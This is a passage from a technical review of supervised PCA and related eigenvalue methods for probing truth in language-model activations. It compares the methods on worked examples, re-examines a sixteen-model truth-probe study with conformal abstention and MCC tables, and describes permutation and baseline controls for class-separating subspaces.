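A penalty of α = 1 therefore cancels the noise and gives the mean difference, while α = 3 gives the maximum margin criterion. A penalty below 1 may still leave an uninformative axis ranked first. With Σ_w = diag(100, 1) and δ = (0, 4), for example, the first axis is uninformative but ranks first until α exceeds 0.92.

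Unequal class sizes distort the balance. If one class holds 90% of the examples, about 81% of all pairs lie within it, 18% join the two classes and 1% lie within the smaller class. Mirkes and colleagues correct this by dividing each weight by the number of pairs of its kind. *Semantic Analysis for Automated Evaluation of the Potential Impact of Research Articles* (Suzen, Gorban and colleagues, 2021) also uses average distances but scales the terms differently, so its α has half the effect. For large classes of equal size, the mean difference corresponds to α = ½ in Mirkes and colleagues' paper and α = 1 in the 2021 paper, so copying a value of α from one to the other changes the method.

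Mirkes and colleagues keep only eigenvectors with non-negative eigenvalues, since any others would reduce H. With two equal classes and α above 1, at most one eigenvalue is positive because Σ_b has rank one.

### Screening coordinates before PCA

The earliest method reviewed in *Supervised PCA* (Ritchie, Balzano and colleagues, 2020) is a two-stage one from Bair and colleagues (2006). It first fits a separate regression between the label and each coordinate, and keeps only the coordinates with large coefficients. It then runs ordinary PCA on the remaining coordinates, without using the labels.

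In the diag(100, 1) example, this works perfectly because the screen removes the first coordinate, which has no relation to the label. But as Ritchie and colleagues point out, the screen also removes coordinates that help only in combination with others. The second coordinate in the correlated-noise example is one of these.

Screening also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the diag(100, 1) example by 45 degrees gives both new coordinates the same mean difference, 2.83, and the same within-class variance, 50.5, so the screen scores them equally. If it keeps both, PCA again returns the noisy direction. The method's consistency proof assumes that the screen selects the right coordinates with high probability. That assumption is doubtful for activations if many coordinates each carry a small part of the class difference.

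### Maximising dependence on the labels

Barshan and colleagues (2011) choose the projection whose output depends most strongly on the labels. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares how similar each pair of examples is after projection with how similar their labels are. A function called a kernel defines each kind of similarity. With sufficiently rich kernels, the criterion is zero only if the projected data and the labels are independent.

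With linear kernels, similarity is just a product. Code the labels as yᵢ = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Apart from a constant, the estimated dependence along a unit vector u is

∑ᵢ∑ⱼ yᵢyⱼ uᵀ(zᵢ − μ) uᵀ(zⱼ − μ) = [∑ᵢ yᵢ uᵀ(zᵢ − μ)]²

The true statements contribute n₊uᵀ(μ₊ − μ) to the sum in brackets, and the false ones contribute −n₋uᵀ(μ₋ − μ). Each contribution equals (n₊n₋/n)uᵀδ, so the dependence is (2n₊n₋/n)²(uᵀδ)². It is largest when u points along δ and zero when the two are at right angles. For two classes, the method therefore returns only the mean difference. A different kernel on the labels would not add a second direction, because two labels vary along only one dimension after centring.

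In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that this criterion is not designed to preserve the variance of the data. It can also give too much weight to directions that correlate with the label only because they correlate with other, informative directions. Unlike δ, the Fisher direction corrects for such correlations through Σ_w⁻¹.

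### Joining the mean difference to principal components

A researcher who wants several directions for two classes can take the mean difference δ as the first and find the rest by PCA. Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues (2017) call this method LOL, for "Linear Optimal Low-rank" projection, in *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification*. The remaining k − 1 directions are the top eigenvectors of Σ_w, the covariance of the data after each example's class mean is subtracted. A classifier such as Fisher's then uses the data projected onto all k directions.

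LOL includes the eigenvectors of Σ_w that point along the noisiest directions so that the classifier can use them to cancel noise that also affects δ, as the second coordinate did in the correlated example. In the diag(100, 1) example, LOL with k = 1 keeps only δ and reaches 97.7% accuracy, while the sPCA probe is at chance.

Vogelstein and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with 100 examples and 1,000 coordinates, keeping three directions each time. When the class difference lay along the direction of greatest variance, all the methods did well. In a second simulation, the coordinates with more variance had smaller class differences. PCA still found part of the difference, but with projection onto the eigenvectors of Σ_w alone, the classifier performed at chance. LOL and a sparse classifier, which uses only a few coordinates, both came close to the best possible accuracy. After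 a random rotation of the same data, the sparse classifier failed and only LOL still performed well, which fits the weakness of screening.

Vogelstein and colleagues also prove, for Gaussian classes and large enough samples, that LOL is at least as good as PCA if δ carries more information about the class than the last principal component PCA keeps. This condition is plausible when k is large. The proof does not show that LOL beats a tuned ridge, which also uses both δ and Σ_w.

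### Balancing prediction against reconstruction

Ritchie and colleagues treat supervised PCA as two tasks at once: predicting the label and reconstructing the activations from k directions. With the directions as the columns of L, their method minimises

prediction loss + τ ∑ᵢ ‖zᵢ − LLᵀzᵢ‖²

where the activations are centred and τ sets the balance. (They call it λ.) With a logistic loss, a large τ gives nearly the directions of PCA, and a small τ gives those of a logistic regression restricted to k dimensions. No eigenvalue problem solves this, so the method searches step by step over matrices with perpendicular columns of length one.

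The right τ, like the right ridge strength λ, depends on the units of the activations. In the diag(100, 1) example with k = 1, choosing the second axis instead of the first lowers the average logistic loss from 0.69 to about 0.06 but raises the reconstruction error from 5 to 100. The second axis is therefore better only if τ is below about 0.007.

One way to set τ is by maximum likelihood. Ritchie and colleagues model the activations as Gaussian, with extra variance in the k chosen directions, and the label as a random outcome that depends only on the projected activation. The estimated noise variance then determines the weight on reconstruction, so there is no need to search over τ. They report lower prediction error and more explained variance than earlier supervised PCA methods. An older likelihood method, supervised probabilistic PCA, gives the activations and the labels equal emphasis,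 and its results depend on how many coordinates each has, which is awkward for a probe whose activations have thousands of coordinates and whose label has one.

Principal covariates classification, the method Jorgensen and colleagues propose, also trades reconstruction for prediction but keeps the eigenvalue solution. It first trains an ordinary linear classifier and collects its scores in a matrix Z. With the centred activations as the rows of X, it then finds the leading eigenvectors of

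αXXᵀ + (1 − α)ZZᵀ

Here α is a mixing parameter between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α of the pairwise method. The result is PCA at α = 1, while at α = 0 with two classes, only the classifier's direction remains. *Improving Sample and Feature Selection with Principal Covariates Regression* (2020) describes the same behaviour in the regression method from which this one derives, where the second component is zero if there is a single target. For two classes, Jorgensen and colleagues suggest a small non-zero α such as 0.05, which preserves the classifier's boundary and adds a second axis for plotting.

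Their example is a set of 7,660 molecules, most of them non-toxic. After PCA, a logistic regression labelled every molecule non-toxic. Lowering α made the toxic ones easier to separate, and the regression then outperformed one trained on all the original features. In most uses, though, the supervised part of the map is only as good as the classifier that produced Z, so the method is better suited to showing an existing probe's results than to finding a better probe.

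scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.decomposition._pcovc*, a Python implementation, uses α = 0.5 by default and warns users to scale the data first. The diag(100, 1) example shows why. If the scores have variance 1 and the activations are unscaled, the informative axis comes first only when α is below about 0.01. Dividing the activations by one constant so that their total variance is 1 raises the threshold to about 0.52. The matrix above has n rows and needs no inverse. An equivalent d × d form requires the inverse square root of XᵀX.

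### Eigenvalue methods for language models

Unlike most data, a statement about the world has a negation with the opposite truth value. Burns and colleagues used this in 2022 to train probes without truth labels. Their Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. They also proposed a simpler method, CRC-TPC, which takes the difference between the activations for each statement and its negation, and keeps the top principal component of these differences.

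EleutherAI, a research group, explains why the simpler method can work. The variance of a difference A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The top component therefore favours directions with high variance and directions along which a statement and its negation move in opposite ways. VINC-S, the group's extension, gives these two criteria separate weights and adds two more. It takes the leading eigenvector of a weighted sum of four matrices:

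- The variance matrix rewards directions along which different statements have different scores, after averaging over paraphrases.
- The invariance matrix penalises directions along which paraphrases of the same statement have different scores.
- The negation matrix rewards a negative covariance between statements and their negations.
- The supervision matrix is proportional to δδᵀ and rewards a difference between the means of true and false statements.

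When all the weight is on supervision, VINC-S returns the mean difference. The invariance term resembles a negative γ, but it includes only the within-class variance that comes from wording.

EleutherAI tested the method on 12 tasks with models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over layers, the best weightings scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. Even this small lead is doubtful, because the best weightings were picked from a search over many. The variance and supervision terms helped about equally, and the negation term hurt performance.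 EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, start from the problem that a direction with almost no variance trivially satisfies the CCS consistency condition, because every probability along it is close to 0.5. They therefore measure consistency relative to the variance along the direction. For each pair, they compute the sum of the two activations, which cancels whatever differs in sign, and the difference, which cancels whatever the two share. A good direction has little variance in the sums compared with the original activations.

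The comparison can be a subtraction, like the maximum margin criterion, or a ratio, like the Fisher criterion. When Schouten and Bloem subtract, the separate variances of statements and negations cancel, leaving only the covariance between them, which is the negation term of VINC-S on its own. The ratio version solves a generalised eigenvalue problem and requires inverting the total covariance. In either version, starting from the differences instead of the sums gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order.

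On nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, both versions matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable, and neither depends on random starting weights. CRC-TPC projects onto the direction in which the differences vary most, which can miss the class information. With activations taken at the full stop, it scored 56% on number comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the subtraction version scored 93%, 99% and 93%. The class information was in components with less variance, where the fourth separated the comparisons with 94% accuracy, and the second separated the cities with 97% and the reviews with 92%.

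The negation term thus did well here but did harm in EleutherAI's experiments, perhaps because the tests differed. Schouten and Bloem tested on the same kind of data they trained on, while EleutherAI tested transfer to harder questions and to prompts that elicit errors.

The eigenvalues can also reveal a badly built dataset. If the pairs differ only in truth, only the first eigenvalue should stand out. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The first direction classified at about chance, and its most extreme examples differed in sentiment, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Another dataset had four versions of each statement about a city, varying the country and whether the statement included "not". The first direction separated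 true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without "not", and the third tracked whether "not" was present.

The table compares the methods for two classes, with n smaller than d. The last column assumes Σ_w = diag(100, 1), δ = (0, 4) and classes of equal size. For the methods that use pairs, it also assumes that the noise in a statement is independent of the noise in its negation.

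| Method | Objective | Directions available | Inverse needed | First direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA; nearly the same for the sum matrix M | Most total variance | Up to n − 1 | No | (1, 0) |
| Fisher | Highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance | 1 | Yes | (0, 1) |
| Mean difference; Barshan with linear kernels | Most between-class variance | 1 | No | (0, 1) |
| Maximum margin criterion | Between-class minus within-class variance | 1 | No | (0, 1) |
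| Weighted pairs | Distance between classes minus α times distance within them | Up to n − 1 if α < 1, otherwise 1 | No | (0, 1) if α > 0.92 |
| Bair | Most variance among screened coordinates | At most the number of coordinates kept | No | (0, 1) |
| LOL | δ first, then most within-class variance | Up to n − 1 | No | (0, 1) |
| Logistic supervised PCA | Low prediction loss plus τ times reconstruction error | Any chosen k | No | (0, 1) if τ < 0.007 and k = 1 |
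| Principal covariates classification | Reconstruction of activations and classifier scores | Up to n − 1, or 1 at α = 0 | Only in the d × d form | (0, 1) if α < 0.52, total variance scaled to 1 |
| VINC-S | Weighted sum of four criteria | Several, but it uses 1 | No | (0, 1) with supervision only, (1, 0) with variance only |
| Contrastive eigenproblem, subtraction | Most negative covariance within pairs | Several | No | (0, 1) |
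| Contrastive eigenproblem, ratio | The same covariance relative to total variance | Several | Yes | (0, 1) |

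## Results on true and false statements in sixteen language models

The sPCA probe's accuracy depends on how much of the difference between true and false statements lies in the leading components, which only an experiment can measure. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe alongside five other methods. It scored slightly higher than their version of the Fisher probe within a dataset and transferred better to other datasets. Both scored far below probes trained on a third class as well, partly because the test statements included that class.

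### Datasets and models

The three datasets use simple templates that pair a city with a country, a drug with a disease, or a noun with a related noun. About half of the statements contain "not". The facts come from GeoNames (a geographical database), DrugBank and the WordsAPI dictionary.

Each dataset also has statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made the names by chaining short groups of letters according to how often each group follows another in real names. They removed any name that matched a real one in databases or word lists, and also checked the city, country, drug and disease names with web searches. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained. A model cannot have learned whether Staakess is in Marbate, so the label for such statements is "neither".

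| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Share "neither" | Training / calibration / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 24% | 3,999 / 1,398 / 1,855 |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 14% | 3,849 / 1,327 / 1,727 |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | 41% | 4,717 / 1,628 / 2,155 |

The sixteen open models have between 3.2 and 14.8 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their developers released them between February and September 2024. Seven are base models and nine are chat versions, including two Llama models tuned on biomedical data. For each probe, model and dataset, the published score is the highest over all layers, which biases every score somewhat upward.

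### How a two-class probe abstains

The sPCA probe learns only the labels "true" and "false", so it needs an extra rule to output "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, which converts a classifier's score into a set of plausible labels. The rule relies on true and false statements from a calibration set held out from training.

Let s be the probe's score for a new statement, positive for "true" and negative for "false", and let y be a candidate label, +1 or −1. The product ys, called the margin here, is positive when the score supports the label. Each calibration statement also has a margin, computed with its correct label. The candidate label stays in the set if

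(1 + number of calibration margins no larger than ys) / (1 + number of calibration statements) > 0.1

If the new statement comes from the same distribution as the calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. When the set contains exactly one label, the probe predicts it. When the set contains both labels or none, the probe abstains, which counts as a prediction of "neither".

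With 99 calibration statements, a label is included in the set if its margin is at least as large as the tenth-smallest calibration margin. If the tenth-smallest is 0.8, a score of 2 gives "true", a score of −2 gives "false", and a score of 0.3 leaves the set empty. For a less accurate probe, the tenth-smallest might be −0.5, and a score of 0.3 would then leave both labels in the set.

In both cases the probe abstains only when the score falls in a band around zero, so a statement with an extreme score always receives a confident label, however unusual its activation. The rule can therefore detect invented statements only if they score near the boundary between true and false, and training a two-class probe does not ensure that they do. The 90% guarantee does not cover invented statements either, because this calibration uses none.

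### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The experiment measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If a is the accuracy, tₖ the share of statements in class k and pₖ the share of predictions of class k, then

MCC = (a − ∑ₖ pₖtₖ) / √[(1 − ∑ₖ pₖ²)(1 − ∑ₖ tₖ²)]

The sum in the numerator is the expected accuracy if the predictions were unrelated to the labels. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random predictions score 0 on average.

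Invented statements limit the MCC that a two-class probe can reach. Suppose a probe classifies every true and false city statement correctly and labels half of the invented statements "true" and half "false". Its accuracy is 0.758, the sum is 0.379 and the denominator is 0.572, so its MCC is only 0.66. The same behaviour would score 0.77 on drugs and 0.51 on words. A low score on words may therefore reflect the 41% of statements that are invented rather than a failure to separate true from false.

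It is also unclear whether the published scores count abstentions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that they calculate the MCC for their own method only on statements where the probe did not abstain. They describe the two-class probes' abstentions as "neither" predictions, which would count toward the score. But recalculating the mean-difference probe's scores from its published confusion matrices suggests that they left out its abstentions too. On statements about drugs, the probe would score about 0.31 for the chat version of Gemma-7B with abstentions counted and 0.52 without them, and the published score is 0.48. For the base Gemma-2-9B, it would score 0.46 with abstentions and 0.56 without them, and the published score is 0.56.

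This check assumes that the test set has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, and it does not always reproduce the published score. For the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on cities, it gives 0.55 and 0.57, while the published score is 0.80, so some matrices may come from different layers. If the scores do omit abstentions, abstaining on a true or false statement does not lower a probe's score, and the scores overstate its performance on the full test set.

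### Scores of the sPCA probe

The table gives the MCC of the sPCA probe with conformal prediction. "Last token" means the probe uses only the final token's activation, as in training. "Whole sentence" means it scores every token and assigns the class with the highest score on any token.

| Model | Cities, last token | Cities, whole sentence | Drugs, last token | Drugs, whole sentence | Words, last token |
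|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
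| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
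| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last-token scores extend about 0.02 to 0.04 either way. On cities, the average of 0.72 is above the 0.66 of the hypothetical probe that never abstains, so abstention must have prevented some errors. On drugs, the average of 0.59 is well below the hypothetical probe's 0.77, which suggests mistakes on real statements. The word scores all lie between 0.38 and 0.44, which is expected if the invented statements lower every model's score by a similar amount.

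Whole-sentence scores are much less stable. On words, they are below 0.2 in every model except the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B, which scores about 0.36. Across the three datasets, 17 of the 48 model-dataset pairs score exactly 0.00 at their best layer, all of them in chat models. A probe gets this score when it gives every statement the same label.

The scoring rule makes such failures likely. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores for earlier tokens can be arbitrary, and a single extreme score anywhere in the sentence determines the label. Under this rule, the city score for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, but the drug score fell from 0.58 to 0.00. Scoring only the last token of a claim avoids the problem, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that in ordinary text it is often unknown where a claim ends.

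### Comparison with the other methods

The mean-difference probe here uses the Fisher direction, Σ_w⁻¹δ, so its comparison with the sPCA probe is between the two constructions on the same activations. The third two-class probe is TTPD, the truth-and-polarity probe.

Two of the other methods have three classes. The multiclass SVM combines three linear support vector machines, one for each label, and trains on last-token activations. sAwMIL, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose, also has one classifier per label but learns from every token in a statement. Its training data marks which tokens complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in the statement about Riga.

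Zero-shot prompting labels a statement without a probe. The model receives the statement in a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the six answer options determine the label. Two of the options correspond to "neither".

The table shows averages over the sixteen models, calculated from each model's published scores. The average for the multiclass SVM on cities with last-token scoring covers fifteen models.

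| Method | Cities, last token | Drugs, last token | Words, last token | Cities, whole sentence | Drugs, whole sentence | Words, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sPCA | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Mean difference (Fisher direction) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| TTPD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Multiclass SVM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
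| sAwMIL | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Zero-shot prompting averaged 0.44 on cities, 0.29 on drugs and 0.13 on words. It did worse than the two-class probes with last-token scoring but better than all three with whole-sentence scoring. Some of its scores were low because the models didn't use the answer format. The base Mistral-7B, for example, put most of its probability outside the valid options on every statement. Small changes in the wording of the question also changed the scores considerably.

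With last-token scoring, the sPCA probe scored slightly higher than the Fisher direction overall. It did better in 11 of 16 models on cities and in 15 of 16 on drugs, with one tie. On words, the two were almost equal. The models were tested on the same statements and several are versions of one another, so the sixteen results are not independent.

The result does not show that high-variance directions are better in general. The mean-difference probe's printed formula has no ridge term, so its scores depend on how the code handles a non-invertible Σ_w. A Fisher probe with a tuned ridge might match the sPCA probe's scores, which might themselves change with a different k.

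### Transfer to other datasets

To test transfer, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained each probe on one dataset and evaluated it on the other two. The next table shows the MCC with last-token scoring, averaged over models. The bottom row gives the same averages for the hypothetical two-class probe that classifies all real statements correctly and never abstains.

| Method | Trained on cities | Trained on drugs | Trained on words |
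|---|---|---|---|
| sPCA | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Mean difference (Fisher direction) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| TTPD | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Multiclass SVM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Perfect on real statements, no abstention | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

A probe trained on words scored higher on the other datasets (0.54) than on words (0.41). The much lower share of invented statements in the other two datasets can explain this. With whole-sentence scoring, the probes barely transferred between datasets. The sPCA probe scored 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11, and the mean-difference probe scored 0.04 or less.

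The sPCA probe's lead over the Fisher direction is larger here than within a dataset, possibly because the Fisher direction, Σ_w⁻¹δ, relies on correlations between coordinates that hold for cities but not for drugs. A direction confined to the leading components may rely less on such correlations.

The TTPD results complicate that explanation, because TTPD's truth direction is also the Fisher direction when the covariance has an inverse, yet TTPD transferred much better than the mean-difference probe. TTPD adds a coordinate for negation and fits a logistic regression to both coordinates, whereas the mean-difference probe places its threshold halfway between the training classes. The sPCA probe also fits a regression to several coordinates, and some of them may track negation. The transfer scores are not enough to separate these effects.

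### The advantage of training on "neither"

The sPCA probe differs from the three-class probes in both method and training labels, and both differences could contribute to the large gap between them. The SVM and sAwMIL learned from thousands of statements labelled "neither", while the sPCA probe had none and depended on the band around zero. The SVM's lead grows with the share of invented statements, from 0.23 on drugs to 0.25 on cities and 0.48 on words. This suggests that the additional labels account for much of the gap.

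A fairer comparison would fit a three-class regression to the sPCA probe's k coordinates, or test every probe on true and false statements alone. If the sPCA probe still did much worse, the projection would be the likely cause.

Being able to abstain also gives sAwMIL an advantage over the SVM, which must always answer. When sAwMIL must answer on every statement, its scores within a dataset are 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on drugs and 0.87 on words, slightly below the SVM's last-token scores. Its lead in transfer shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.04. sAwMIL's clear advantage is in whole-sentence scoring, where its score barely drops while the SVM's falls by about half.

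A probe could score high on "neither" by recognising unfamiliar names rather than detecting missing knowledge. The invented names in all three datasets come from the same kind of letter-chaining procedure, so this ability might transfer from invented cities to invented drugs even if it has nothing to do with truth.

### Proxies for truth

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the two-class probes find proxies, directions that partly reflect truth but also pick up spurious correlations. They cite the weak transfer, the drop in whole-sentence scores, and the confident labels for invented statements. In the base Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe labelled about 90% of true city statements correctly, but it labelled 66% of the invented ones "true" and 17% "false". In the base Gemma-7B, it labelled 79% of the invented ones "false".

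These errors show that the probe cannot be used to detect unknown facts, but they are weaker evidence that its direction is unrelated to truth. A model could represent true and false along one direction and still place invented statements far from the midpoint, where the conformal rule would give them confident labels. The invented statements are labelled mostly "true" in one model and mostly "false" in another, which suggests that their position along this direction is largely arbitrary.

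Transfer tests the proxy explanation better, but the transfer scores also include invented statements. The sPCA probe reached roughly 60% to 75% of the score of a probe that makes no errors on real statements and never abstains. This result is compatible with a direction that partly tracks truth across subjects, together with components specific to each dataset.

How a study treats statements that are neither true nor false may also change the direction a probe finds. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) trains a linear probe to separate true from not-true statements and measures how far its boundary moves when the definition of truth changes.

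### Limits and larger models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that their statements are all in English, each relate only two things, and use a simple "not" for negation. They also say the invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model does not know. They tested only linear probes and single statements, so the results do not cover non-linear patterns or conversations. The models are all open, and the results may not hold for much smaller or larger ones.

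The newest of these models dates from September 2024 and the largest has fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether the leading components of larger or more recent models separate true from false statements better or worse. Comparisons between sizes within this range are also limited. From the 7-billion to the 14-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen-2.5, the sPCA probe's last-token score rose from 0.66 to 0.71 on cities and from 0.55 to 0.59 on drugs, and stayed at 0.41 on words.

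Prompting improved much more between the same two models, from 0.55 to 0.82 on cities, from 0.33 to 0.52 on drugs and from 0.16 to 0.35 on words. On cities, prompting the larger model outperformed the sPCA probe with last-token scoring, which happened in none of the other 47 combinations. The probe's advantage over prompting might disappear in larger models, but two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

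## How to test a class-separating subspace

The sPCA probe's scores show that a classifier can partly recover truth labels from a few components of an activation. But with thousands of coordinates, a fitting procedure can find directions that separate the training classes whatever the labels mean, so a researcher has to rule out overfitting. Even a separation that holds on new statements may have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, the researcher has to change the activations and measure the output.

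### Keeping test data out of the projection

Held-out scoring works only if the test data play no part in any fitted step, including the means, the eigenvectors, the choice of k and λ, and the final classifier. A common mistake is to compute the subspace from all the examples and cross-validate only the classifier. With 4,096 coordinates and 3,030 statements, the maximal data piling direction of the full set gives all the statements in a class the same score. Even with random labels, a threshold fitted to 80% of those scores would classify the other 20% perfectly.

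How much this error inflates accuracy depends on how much the method uses the labels. The sPCA probe's eigenvectors hardly depend on them, so its accuracy would rise very little, but the same error could make a Fisher direction appear to separate the classes perfectly.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how much separation the fitting procedure produces by itself. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the score, then does this again with new shuffles, often 1,000 in total. If b of B shuffles score at least as high as the correct labels, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.001.

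The earlier example has 4,096 coordinates, a within-class variance of 1 in every direction, 3,030 statements and true class means 4 apart. The estimated class means are about 4.6 apart. With shuffled labels they are still about 2.3 apart, because small sampling errors add up over thousands of coordinates. A distance of 2.3 would therefore be no evidence of a class difference, but 4.6 is far outside the range that shuffling produces.

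The shuffle has to preserve groups in the data. If many activations come from one conversation and share a label, they should still share one after the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled data contain more independent labels than the real data, and the p-value is usually too small.

A more specific test is to shuffle the labels only while fitting the subspace, then train and test the classifier inside it with the correct labels. If accuracy stays the same, the labels did not help to choose the directions. The algebra of the sum matrix predicts this result for the sPCA probe. An ordinary permutation test could still give the probe a very small p-value, because shuffling also makes the final logistic regression less accurate. Such a p-value would be evidence that the activations contain information about the label, but not that supervision improved the projection.

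### Random and PCA subspaces of equal dimension

A low-dimensional projection can change a classifier's accuracy whatever its directions are, so a class-separating subspace should be compared with another subspace of the same dimension. Random subspaces are the easiest baseline to beat. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps, on average, k/d of the squared length of δ. In the example above, projecting onto ten random dimensions reduces the separation from 4 to about 0.2 and the best possible accuracy from 97.7% to about 54%.

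The top k principal components are a harder comparison, because they contain much more of the variance. If a supervised subspace does no better, the labels added nothing to the choice of directions. The sPCA probe's subspace is nearly the same as this control, so the result of comparing them is predictable. A more useful comparison would be with a subspace of equal dimension that does use the labels, such as the span of δ and k − 1 principal components.

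Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, compared supervised and PCA subspaces in conversations. They wrote 30 personas that vary in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and had three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters play each one. Each persona had four conversations on each of five topics, for a total of 600 conversations per model, each with 15 replies. They took the activations from the last token before a reply.

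The supervised subspace comes from a logistic regression trained on standardised activations to tell the 30 personas apart. The regression's weights form a matrix with one row per persona. The top ten right singular vectors of this matrix span the subspace. These are the perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared weights. With two classes, the same method would give only one direction, because the two rows would be opposites.

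A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicted each test activation's persona from the ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity to it. The table shows the AUC at the deepest layer studied, averaged over comparisons of each persona with all the others. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all coordinates | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
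| Nearest neighbours, all coordinates | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Nearest neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Nearest neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Sun and colleagues fitted both subspaces on training conversations only. The supervised subspace scored 0.14 to 0.17 higher in every model. PCA did not improve on the full activations at any number of components they tried, from 1 to 50. Removing up to 25 leading components from the full activations did not help either, so a few oversized components do not explain the weak nearest-neighbour scores.

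The PCA scores do not predict how well the sPCA probe would do, because directions with high variance have more influence on which activations are neighbours, whereas the sPCA probe divides each component by roughly its standard deviation and fits the weights by regression. A logistic regression on the same ten components might score much higher than 0.749 in Llama. The split also limits the result, because the two halves contain different conversations but the same personas, and the instructions that define each persona are part of the model's input in both. The subspace may therefore distinguish 30 sets of instructions rather than 30 characters.

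Supervised projection does not always help. On 1,000 single sentences with five grades of sentiment, it changed the nearest-neighbour AUC by −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063 in the three models. For the five emotions of the personas, it raised the AUC by 0.095, 0.130 and 0.154. When Sun and colleagues reduced the persona data to about 1,000 activations, the gains shrank to 0.081, 0.046 and 0.077. On the sentiment data, a linear probe was only 0.03 to 0.09 better than nearest neighbours before projection, so there was less room for improvement. The comparison does not show that using conversations rather than single sentences caused the difference.

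### Classes that separate without supervision

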